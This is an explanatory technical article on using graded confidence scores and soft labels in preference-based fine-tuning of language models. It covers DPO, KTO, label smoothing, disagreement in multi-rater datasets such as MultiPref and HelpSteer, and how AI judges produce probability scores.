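# Graded Confidence Scores and Soft Labels in Preference-Based Fine-Tuning

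## How preference labels are used in fine-tuning

Preference-based fine-tuning is one of the last stages in making a language model. By then the model has learned to continue text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers. It now learns from the judgements of a rater, which can be a person or another language model, called an AI judge. The rater picks the better of two answers to a prompt, or marks a single answer good or bad. The standard methods keep only a binary label, which records the verdict but not how close the call was. The alternative is to train on a number between 0 and 1.

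The running example is a pair of answers from MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters compare each of about 10,000 pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) print the pair in *Diverging Preferences*. The prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift. One answer is 356 words long and works through a numbered list of factors, beginning with style. The other says in 53 words that it depends on the individual's taste.

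### From comparisons to rewards

Most methods for learning from comparisons rest on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), now usually called the reward, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing, and the model cannot distinguish a pair of excellent answers from a pair of terrible ones. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* objects to the model's assumptions about people, because preferences shift with context and framing, can be circular, and have many dimensions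 that the model reduces to one number.

A reward model is a neural network that predicts r. Training fits it to recorded comparisons by minimising −log σ(r_w − r_l), where w marks the winning answer and l the losing one. This loss is small when r_w is well above r_l.

Graded labels were part of this scheme early on. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. They stored each judgement as a distribution over the two clips, with all the weight on one clip for a clear choice and half on each for "equally good", and they discarded pairs that the rater could not compare. They also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people sometimes err even when the choice is obvious. This caps the predicted probability of any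 preference at 0.95. The method that later became usual for language models records only a winner and a loser.

### Direct preference optimisation

In the classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model is a halfway stage. A second round of training adjusts the language model π so that its answers earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy, the reference model π_ref:

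maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the trained model's answers. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift from the reference model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model with a change of variables. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales:

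π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The normalising sum Z(x) runs over all possible answers, and nobody can compute it for a language model. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from the reward of another. What remains is the margin

h = β [log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))]

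and the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the reward-model loss with h in place of the reward difference: **−log σ(h)**.

Suppose the raters preferred the short necklace answer. Training starts from the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero, h is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the short answer relative to the long one, with a weight proportional to 1 − σ(h), which is greatest where the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* that because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, the preferred answer's probability can fall during training as long as the rejected answer's falls faster.

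*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) still describes DPO as a standard objective for training on a fixed set of preferences. Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 among the 2025 models that used DPO or a variant, and regards it as a way to get a solid model, though not the best one.

### Why a target of exactly 1 has no finite optimum

A binary label sets the target probability for the winner to 1, which σ(h) never reaches. The table shows a single pair as its margin h grows. The last column gives the factor by which the odds between the two answers must change from their value under the reference model. This factor is exp(h/β), with β = 0.1.

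| Margin h | Predicted probability | Loss | Shift in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | none |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 22,000-fold |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 490-million-fold |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 2 × 10¹⁷-fold |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 6 × 10³⁴-fold |

Shifts this large are possible because the probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of its hundreds of tokens (word pieces). Cutting the probability of each of 400 tokens by 5% makes the whole answer about 800 million times less likely. Each row of the table also has a lower loss than the one above it, however many rows are added. With a target of 0.88, by contrast, the loss is lowest at h = 2.

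Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) concluded in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one answer always wins, the Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite reward gap, and the optimal model gives the losing answer a probability of zero whatever the strength of the KL penalty (β). The penalty therefore fails to limit drift where the labels look most certain. Small samples make many labels look certain when they are not. If 80% of people prefer the short necklace answer, four raters will all pick it 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and a label from a single rater will always look certain.

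In real runs the margins stay finite because training stops early and the pairs share one set of parameters, so no margin can grow independently. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also suggest that the older recipe suffers less because, in practice, its separate reward model underfits the data and never reaches the extreme rewards. DPO loses this restraint. The argument therefore shows which direction a binary label pushes a model, but how far the model moves has to be measured.

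### Learning from single answers

Preference pairs cost more to collect than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loss for these single-answer ratings. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value uncertain outcomes. According to the theory, people measure gains and losses from a reference point, care less about each further unit, and weigh losses more heavily than gains, by a factor of 2.25 for the median person in the original experiments.

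Write r for the plain log-ratio log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), without the factor β. The value of an answer is

- v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if the label is "good" (desirable),
- v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the label is "bad" (undesirable),

and the loss is the average of **λ_y − v**, where λ_y is whichever of the two weights applies. The logistic function replaces the power function of the original theory, which proved numerically unstable in training.

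The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, so an answer counts as a gain only if its probability has risen by more than the model's general drift. Suppose the short necklace answer is labeled "good", its log-ratio r is 15, z₀ is 5, β is 0.1 and λ_D is 1. Then v is σ(1), or 0.73. If the model had raised the log-ratios of all answers, z₀ would have risen along with r and v would not have changed. Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling from the model at every step, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it roughly. They match each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative result with zero. The whole batch shares the estimate, and no gradient flows through it.

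The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise keeping λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) between 1 and 1.5, where n_D and n_U are the numbers of good and bad examples. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, λ_U stays at 1 and λ_D is between 10 and 15. They suggest a ratio below 1 for tasks where avoiding bad output matters more, such as preventing toxicity.

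The largest practical difference from DPO is that KTO's value function flattens at both ends, so the gradient is strongest for answers near the reference point and fades for those far away on either side. When the model places an example firmly on the wrong side of its label, four units from the midpoint of the logistic curve, DPO multiplies the gradient by 0.98 and KTO by 0.018. Ignoring such an example helps when its label is wrong, but it also keeps the model from learning from hard examples with correct labels, a risk that Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge. With z₀ held fixed, a "good" label still rewards every further increase in r, though by less and less, so the flattening does not create a finite optimum.

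In the 2024 KTO paper's experiments on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. Most of these experiments split existing preference pairs, marking every winner good and every loser bad, an assumption the paper itself calls naive. Under this assumption, a long necklace answer that lost by three votes to one is simply labeled bad. For numerical ratings, the paper's simplest proposal is to separate good from bad with a threshold and give extreme scores more weight.

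### Label smoothing, and three things called soft labels

Softened targets come from image classification. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) identified the same problem as in the table above, that a classifier can match a target of 1 only by pushing its scores apart without limit, which makes it overconfident and slow to adapt. Its solution, label smoothing, took 0.1 from the correct class's target and spread it evenly over all 1,000 classes, so the correct class had a target of 0.9001 and every other class had 0.0001. Error rates on the ImageNet benchmark fell by about 0.2 percentage points. *Learning with Retrospection* (2020) describes how label smoothing later spread to speech recognition and machine translation, and cites evidence that it improves calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. With two outcomes, the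 targets for smoothing at rate e are usually written as 1 − e and e.

Label smoothing for preferences is called conservative DPO (cDPO), which *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) credits to Eric Mitchell in 2023. The loss for the recorded order is weighted by 1 − e and the loss for the reverse order by e. The smoothing rate e is based on a belief about the whole dataset and is the same for every pair, so the target carries no information about a particular pair. At e = 0.1, the necklace pair has a target of 0.9, and so does a pair in which one answer is plainly false.

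**A probability for each pair** is a different quantity, though it can be used in the same formula. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft preference label p as an estimate of the true probability that the first answer wins. It can come from votes or an AI judge's scores. If three of four raters choose the short necklace answer, p is 0.75 for that answer. If one answer in a pair is false, p might be 1 for the other.

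Other papers attach **a confidence score, c, to each single answer**. *ChatAD* (2026), on finding anomalies in time series, replaces KTO's good-or-bad label with c = σ(κ(S − η)), where S is a quality score out of 100 that mixes AI and human ratings, η is a threshold of 60, and κ, at 0.1, sets the steepness. If the long necklace answer scored 70 and the short one 80, their confidence scores would be 0.73 and 0.88. With a threshold of 75, they would be 0.38 and 0.62, even though the ratings are the same. So c, unlike p, depends on where the designer sets the threshold between good and bad. Knowing p is also not enough to work out c, because a pair with p = 0.5 may consist of two answers with c = 0.95 or two with c = 0.05.

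### Why a label may be uncertain

All three kinds of number soften a preference label, but the reasons for softening it can be quite different. Suppose the necklace data record that the long answer won.

The rater may have preferred the short answer but clicked on the other one by mistake. This is a **flipped label**, where the recorded label is the opposite of the rater's true preference. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues model such errors as random, with the same flip probability, below one half, for every pair. The ideal correction is to reverse the label.

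A rater may also have found the two answers equally useful and picked one only because the form required a choice. The label on such a **near-tie** is nearly random, and reversing it would not improve it. Cho and colleagues base their method on this distinction, sorting pairs into clean, flipped and tied.

Raters can also disagree when none of them is mistaken or indifferent. Some want the full list of considerations before buying jewellery, while others find 356 words too long. Both groups are sure of their view, so the recorded winner depends on who did the rating. This is a **divergent preference**, and Zhang and colleagues use the necklace pair as their example of one caused by length. They found diverging preferences in over 30% of examples across two datasets, and attribute most of the disagreement to taste or vague prompts rather than mistakes.

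With four raters, a near-tie and a divergent preference can both produce two votes against two, and so the same label, p = 0.5. Papers interpret this label differently. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* takes 0.5 to mean that the two answers are equally good. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the preference probability as a share of people, so 0.5 means that people are evenly divided. The difference affects what the model should do, because either necklace answer suits everyone in a near-tie, while any fixed choice disappoints half the users when preferences diverge. Telling the two cases apart requires the individual votes. MultiPref's raters say whether their favourite is slightly or significantly better, so a near-tie produces ties and slight preferences, while a divergent pair produces significant preferences in both directions.

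## What repeated human ratings show about ambiguous preferences

Most preference datasets record one judgement per pair, so no one can check how often a second rater would have chosen differently. Early checks suggested that raters would often disagree. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who labelled its helpful-and-harmless data about 63% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Three later public datasets, MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, include several votes on each pair, which lets researchers study disagreement in more detail.

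### How often the votes split

In MultiPref, two raters with relevant expertise and two ordinary crowdworkers compare each pair of responses. Raters can declare a tie, and Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) report in *ResponseRank* that about 26% of individual judgements are ties.

For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) first asked at least three raters to score each answer on its own for helpfulness, using a five-point scale, and added two more raters when the scores differed by more than two points. Subtracting one answer's score from the other's gives a preference. The raters also compared the two answers directly, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released those votes in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The comparison scale runs from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), and it has no zero because the designers wanted raters to choose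 one answer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same scale in *HelpSteer3-Preference* for 40,476 pairs, including some on science and programming and some in 13 languages other than English.

| Dataset | Raters per pair | Scale | How the votes fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | Slightly or significantly better, or tie | 39% of pairs diverging, 11% with firm votes on both sides |
| HelpSteer2, ratings | 3–5 | Five-point score for each answer | 24% diverging, 15% with firm votes on both sides |
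| HelpSteer2, comparisons | 3–5 | Six steps, no tie | 10% of pairs removed for wide spread; of the rest, 78% unanimous and 22% split |
| HelpSteer3 | 3–5 | Six steps, no tie | Averages peak near −2 and +2 in English text and code, near 0 in other languages |

The figures for diverging pairs come from Zhang and colleagues, who count a pair as diverging if raters chose different winners and at least one of them had a significant preference. For HelpSteer2, that means a score gap of two or more. The 39% and 24% figures leave out pairs where raters disagreed but none had a significant preference, so the share of pairs with any disagreement is higher. Requiring significant preferences on both sides is a stricter test and better fits the idea of a divergent preference. By that test, HelpSteer2 has more conflict than MultiPref, although it has fewer diverging pairs overall. The scales may explain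 part of this, since two five-point scores can easily differ by two, while a MultiPref rater has to choose the word "significantly".

The 78% and 22% follow from how Wang and colleagues processed the comparisons. They kept the three votes closest to one another, dropped the pair if those votes spanned more than two points, and otherwise rounded their mean. The scale has no zero, so the only opposing votes within two points of each other are −1 and +1, and any mixture of these rounds to 0. A final score of 0 therefore means the kept votes were split, and any other score means they all picked the same winner. The split pairs look like near-ties because every kept vote on them was "slightly better".

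The order of the answers also seems to matter most in close calls. Raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and most of that gap came from slight preferences (18.5% for the second answer against 14.8% for the first). This could be because raters favour the answer they read last, or because stronger models wrote more of the second answers. Equal helpfulness scores are weak evidence of a tie, since raters still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal scores.

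### Agreement before and after filtering

Published agreement scores for these datasets run from poor to excellent, depending mostly on the stage at which someone measured them. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa with quadratic weights:

κ = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

D_observed is the average squared distance on the scale between two raters' votes on the same pair, and D_chance is the distance expected if they voted independently. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

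Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, so the squared distance between two raters is 73% of what chance would produce. For the raw HelpSteer2 comparisons, kappa is 0.489. It rises to 0.843 after keeping the three closest votes for each pair and dropping pairs with widely spread votes, and to 0.878 when pairs with a score of 0 are also removed. HelpSteer3 reaches 0.890 after the same selection of votes, with its zero-score pairs still included.

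Some of the improvement in HelpSteer2 reflects better annotation work. The kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 while Wang and colleagues clarified their guidelines and reviewed the annotations, but during the same period they also began keeping only the three ratings that agreed most. Across all stages, they and their vendor excluded about half of all annotations. Keeping only the ratings that agree most raises kappa even if the raters judge poorly. If five raters each chose between two answers by flipping a coin, at least three would choose the same answer, so keeping the three most similar votes would always produce perfect agreement.

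The effect is less extreme on the six-step scale but works in the same direction. The filter turns votes of +2, +2, +2, −2 and −3 into a unanimous, clear win for the second answer, although two of the five raters firmly preferred the first. It discards a pair with votes of −3, −1, +2 and +3, an example from Wang and colleagues. The filter may well suit its purpose of producing clean labels for reward models, and Wang and colleagues concede that some of the differences it removes come from individual taste. But it harms soft preference labels, because it turns a vote share of 0.6 into 1 and deletes many of the divergent pairs.

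### Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues used the individual votes, including those the HelpSteer2 release omitted. They read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset to list the causes of divergence, and three of them independently coded 50 new pairs from each. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
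|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": one answer introduces itself, the other displays a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | The two necklace answers | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Numbered points or headings in a comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
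| Complexity | How technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | A question about physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | A garbled sum that one answer calls impossible to evaluate | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | A prompt with a hostile premise about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
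| Errors in an answer | A false claim about an algorithm | 14% | 24% |

Style is the largest group of causes, and length is the most common single cause of disagreement in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as complexity, length or an underspecified prompt influence more than 75% of the disagreements. Refusals are a far more common cause of disagreement in MultiPref than in the other dataset, and MultiPref takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

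The last row concerns mistakes in the answers, not mistakes by the raters. Raters disagree about a faulty answer when some miss the fault or when they differ on how much it matters. Missing the fault is a rater error, but giving it little weight may not be, so even these figures of 14% and 24% combine rater errors with differences in judgment.

The table is good evidence that many disagreements have an understandable reason, but weaker evidence that the reason caused the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues coded only diverging pairs, and answers from different models often differ in length or format anyway. Showing that length divides raters would also require counting length differences among the pairs on which everyone agreed. The percentages are also rough. With 50 to 100 pairs, a share of 14% has a standard error of 3.5 to 5 points, and the coders agreed only moderately on the full set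 of causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

### Does stated strength predict agreement?

A rater who calls one answer much better gives a graded label directly, without the need for more raters. If the grade carries information, a second rater should agree more often with a strong preference than with a slight one. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) tested this on HelpSteer3 by holding out one rater's vote and comparing it with the others. When the others were unanimous, the held-out rater agreed with them 3.65 percentage points more often if the others' preference was strong (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 4.32).

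The difference is statistically clear but small, and the filter may have created part of it. When three votes span at most two points, a +2 vote cannot occur with a negative vote, but a +1 vote can.

Kaufmann and colleagues gave reward models for MultiPref extra information about which preferences were stronger, and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test set. The raters' own "slight" and "clear" labels added 0.6 points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.41). Agreement among the four raters added 3.0 points. The comparison somewhat favors agreement, which draws on four people, while a stated strength draws on one. The method also learns only from contrasts between differently labeled judgements, and one of the two labels was much more common than the other, which left fewer contrasts to learn from. The time raters took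 to answer, which in simpler tasks tends to be shorter for strong preferences, did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that MultiPref's additional questions, on categories and justifications, obscured the link between response time and preference strength.

Words for the strength of a preference also seem to mean different things to different groups of raters. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI supplied the raters for general, scientific and programming prompts, and their average ratings cluster around "better" for one answer or the other. A second vendor, Translated, supplied the multilingual raters, who hedged far more. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its raters to commit to a preference, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so that the answers differed less. If training is the explanation, a label based on stated strength would partly reflect which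 company employed the rater. Kaufmann and colleagues guard against this by comparing strengths only among ratings from the same person.

### How much a small panel can measure

The alternative is to count votes, but the vote share depends on which raters are sampled. Suppose 70% of all people prefer the short necklace answer, so the ideal soft label is p = 0.7. Among n randomly chosen raters, the share who prefer it has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n).

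| Raters | Standard deviation of the vote share | Majority picks the long answer | Vote is tied | Vote is unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 30% | – | – |
| 3 | 0.26 | 22% | – | 37% |
| 4 | 0.23 | 8% | 26% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 16% | – | 17% |

Five raters are clearly better than one at identifying the response most people prefer, but they give a poor estimate of p, the share of people who prefer it. If p is 0.7, about one in six five-rater panels would produce a label of 0.4 or lower, and another one in six would produce a label of exactly 1. Reducing the label's standard deviation to 0.05 would take 84 raters.

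Inferring the population's preference from a vote is just as hard. A three-to-one vote for the short answer will occur 41% of the time if 70% of people prefer it, 29% if 90% do, and 25% if people are evenly divided, so a single such vote can barely distinguish these cases.

This is less of a problem for training, because the errors cancel over many pairs. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proves that the expected squared error against observed vote shares equals the squared error against the true shares plus a constant. The constant, the average of p(1 − p)/n, does not depend on the model, so the same model minimizes both errors. Majority labels lack this property. In the example, a majority of five picks the short answer 84% of the time, so majority labels overstate the 70% preference however many pairs there are. Soft labels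 from a few raters are therefore reasonable to average over a large dataset, even though each one describes its own pair poorly.

The vote share p depends on how ties are counted. Suppose one MultiPref rater slightly prefers answer A and the other three call a tie. Dropping the ties makes p 1. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which fits reward models to vote shares, counts each tie as half a vote for each answer, so p is 0.625. Dividing A's single vote by all four raters gives 0.25, a value that Halpern and colleagues include in their list of possible MultiPref vote shares. The same votes can thus produce labels ranging from a certain win for A to an apparent loss. Fang and colleagues also discard the most evenly divided pairs, those where p is exactly 0.5.

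Halpern and colleagues report that the majority side holds 63% of the votes on an average MultiPref pair and 74% in HelpSteer2. Coin flips would give 69% with four raters and 75% with three, because a majority always has at least half the votes. Trained raters probably agree more than coin flips would, so these averages should not be used to measure agreement. The treatment of ties probably explains the low figures. A third dataset, of Reddit post summaries with an average of 7.6 raters per pair, reaches 84%, well above the roughly 65% that seven or eight coin flips would give.

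### Error, taste and the choice of raters

Collecting more votes would give a more precise estimate of p but would not explain why raters disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, groups the sources into data, task and annotator. Text may be ambiguous, instructions may be unclear, and raters make mistakes and differ in background and preferences. Any of these could produce a three-to-one vote. The survey separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, and notes that the sources interact.

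The high rate of disagreement does not establish taste as the cause, either. If all four MultiPref raters always had the same firm preference, but each clicked on the wrong answer 3% of the time, at least one wrong click would occur on 11% of pairs (1 − 0.97⁴). That is the share of MultiPref pairs with firm votes on both sides. Nobody believes that raters are otherwise unanimous, and the causes that Zhang and colleagues found make pure error implausible. But a modest rate of wrong clicks could account for a good part of the firm opposition, and coders could not detect those clicks by reading the answers.

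Asking the same raters again would help separate the explanations. A rater who dislikes long answers should choose the short one both times, while one who misclicked or had no real preference will often switch. In these datasets, different people each judge a pair once, so the votes measure agreement between raters, not the consistency of any one rater. HelpSteer raters also wrote a sentence or two justifying each comparison, which could reveal misclicks where the choice contradicts the written reason.

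Even error-free votes would reflect the raters' preferences, which may differ from the users'. Zhang and colleagues report that 189 people recruited through Prolific labeled MultiPref, at about 225 pairs each, and that roughly 1,000 US-based workers labeled HelpSteer2. They judged responses to prompts that other people had written. Someone who asks whether to give a gold or a silver necklace knows how much advice they want and who will wear the necklace, while a rater has to guess. Some of the disagreement over underspecified prompts would disappear if the people who wrote the prompts judged the responses.

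Raters also follow instructions that users never see. HelpSteer3 raters, for example, had to check whether code had enough comments. Quality control narrows the sample further. During HelpSteer2's data collection, the vendor removed the work of raters who consistently had low agreement with others. Carelessness produces low agreement, but so does a steady preference that most other raters do not share.

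## How graded scores are obtained from AI judges, and how far they can be trusted

A panel of four or five people is expensive and gives only a rough estimate of p. An AI judge can attach a probability to every pair without a panel, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimates that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. But the judge's probability then replaces the human one, and a statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), warns that any bias or overconfidence in the judge can then distort the training objective.

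### Five ways to get a number

The most direct method reads **the probabilities of the verdict tokens**. The prompt shows two answers, numbered (1) and (2), and stops just where the verdict should come. At that point the judge has a probability for every possible next token. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-probabilities of "1" and "2", then

p = exp(ℓ₁) / (exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂))

A judge that writes only its verdict computes the same distribution, but the reader sees just one sample from it. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes such a verdict as a one-bit degradation of the probability.

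Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so Lee and colleagues query the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and average the results. If the judge gives the short necklace answer 0.92 when it comes first and 0.48 when it comes second, the label is p = 0.70. Scores of 0.72 and 0.68 would give the same label, even though they barely depend on order.

Averaging the probabilities from the two orders also pulls labels towards 0.5, so strong order effects can make a clear pair look like a near-tie. Suppose the judge's log-odds for the short answer, log(p/(1 − p)), would be 2 without any order effect (p = 0.88), and that position adds 4 in one order and subtracts 4 in the other. The two queries then return 0.998 and 0.119, which average to 0.56. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover the 2.

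Even so, the two probabilities contain information that the two verdicts lose. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this on RewardBench, a set of pairs with known winners. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that often contradicted itself when the order changed. Combining one verdict from each order gave 56.7% accuracy, while averaging the probabilities first and then picking the winner gave 73.1%.

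A judge can also rate one answer at a time, so there is no answer order to swap. **The expected rating** is the sum of k · P(k) over all ratings k, where P(k) is the judge's probability for rating k. Suppose the judge uses a five-point scale. For the long necklace answer, its probabilities are 0.6 for a 5, 0.3 for a 4 and 0.1 for a 3. For the short answer, they are 0.9 for a 5 and 0.1 for a 4. The most likely rating is 5 for both, but the expected ratings are 4.5 and 4.9. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that taking the most likely rating gives many different distributions the same score.

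The 0.4-point gap still has to be converted into a probability. One method Wang and colleagues tested treats the two ratings as independent draws and compares them. In the example, the short answer is rated higher 37% of the time, the long one is rated higher 6% of the time, and they tie 57% of the time. Splitting the ties evenly gives p = 0.655 for the short answer.

**Repeated sampling** works even when the provider hides token probabilities. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, asked their judge about each pair ten times and used the answers to estimate the judge's uncertainty. A score based on ten answers can only change in steps of 0.1, and its sampling error has a standard deviation of up to 0.16.

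The judge can also **write out a number**. This is the easiest method, but models are biased towards certain numbers. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o rated answers on a 99-point scale after some reasoning, it gave each multiple of five an average probability of 0.036 and each adjacent number 0.002.

Finally, **a reward model's scores** become a probability through the Bradley-Terry formula, p = σ(r₁ − r₂). The result depends on the scale of the rewards as well as their order. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged but can turn a p of 0.73 into 0.88. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that the scores of its preference models (another name for reward models) become less calibrated at higher values.

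### From Constitutional AI to RLAIF

*Constitutional AI* was the first work to use AI feedback for reinforcement learning on a language model. To train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmlessness, Anthropic asked a language model which of two answers better fitted a written principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The normalised probabilities of options (A) and (B) became the training targets. These soft labels led to much better results than 0s and 1s. Anthropic's researchers attributed this to the probabilities being fairly well calibrated.

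The method stopped working well when the judge reasoned step by step before its verdict. The judge usually stated which response was better in its reasoning, so the probability that followed was close to 0 or 1, and models trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities. Clamping them to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and clamping them to between 40% and 60% helped more, so the researchers used the narrower range for their main results.

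With the tighter limit, a label of 0.98 becomes 0.6 and a label of 0.02 becomes 0.4. Nearly all the labels were extreme, so nearly all of them ended up at one of these two values. This is effectively label smoothing at a rate of e = 0.4. The clamped labels held almost no information about which pairs were close, so the benefit of clamping must have come mostly from treating every pair with the same caution. The comparison of soft, hard and clamped labels was also qualitative.

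Lee and colleagues made soft labels a standard part of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They trained a reward model on token probabilities from Google's 2023 model PaLM 2, averaged over both orders of presenting the two candidate summaries. People preferred summaries from the model trained with this reward model to those of the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. AI labels could evidently replace human ones for this task. It is unclear whether soft labels helped, because the human labels were binary, so the comparison changed both the source and the form of the labels.

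To check the judge itself, Lee and colleagues rounded each soft label to a winner and compared it with the human choice. This tests which summary the label favors, but not how strongly. The largest judge matched people on 78% of summary pairs and the smallest on 62.7%. They compared the 78% with a 73–77% agreement rate among human raters. This comparison somewhat favors the judge, because they had kept only summary pairs on which the human rater was highly confident.

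### Score saturation and the effect of reasoning

Judges that rate answers one at a time tend to give too many top marks. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, call this score saturation. Good answers all receive a 5, so the ratings no longer separate them. Their system builds preference datasets using a large open model, Qwen 3 235B, as the judge. It rates each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and averages the four ratings. The researchers compared expected ratings with plain integers on 60,829 pairs, with and without reasoning.

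| Scoring method | Preferred answer scored higher | Ties | Unreadable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected rating | 76.70% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Plain integer | 75.36% | 14.7% | 275 |
| Expected rating after reasoning | 73.54% | 11.3% | 120 |
| Plain integer after reasoning | 73.37% | 12.1% | 20,181 |

Expected ratings clearly eliminate ties, but the win rates are weaker evidence that they break the ties correctly. Melikidze and colleagues count a win only if the preferred answer scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as a failure. The integer ratings scored the wrong answer higher on 9.9% of pairs, and the expected ratings did so on 23.3%. Settling each tie with a coin flip would raise the integers' win rate to 82.7%, well above that of the expected ratings. The team's results on RewardBench 2 are more favourable to expected ratings, which scored 0.744, compared with 0.698 for the most likely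 rating.

Wang and colleagues gave half a point for a tie, which makes the test fairer. The expected value beat the most likely judgement in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges rated answers individually without reasoning, using the expected rating instead of the most likely one raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama's from 72.2% to 79.3%. On pairs where the most likely ratings tied, the expected ratings picked the right answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, so the ties hid useful information about which answer was better. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that soft scoring usually does better, although the best rating scale varied by judge and dataset.

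Reasoning removes much of this signal. Melikidze and colleagues found that, with reasoning switched on, Qwen put all of its measurable probability on a single rating for every aspect of both answers in 88.4% of the pairs they tested. The expected value of such a distribution is just that integer rating. Wang and colleagues found the same effect when GPT-4o chose between two answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of its judgement was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it.

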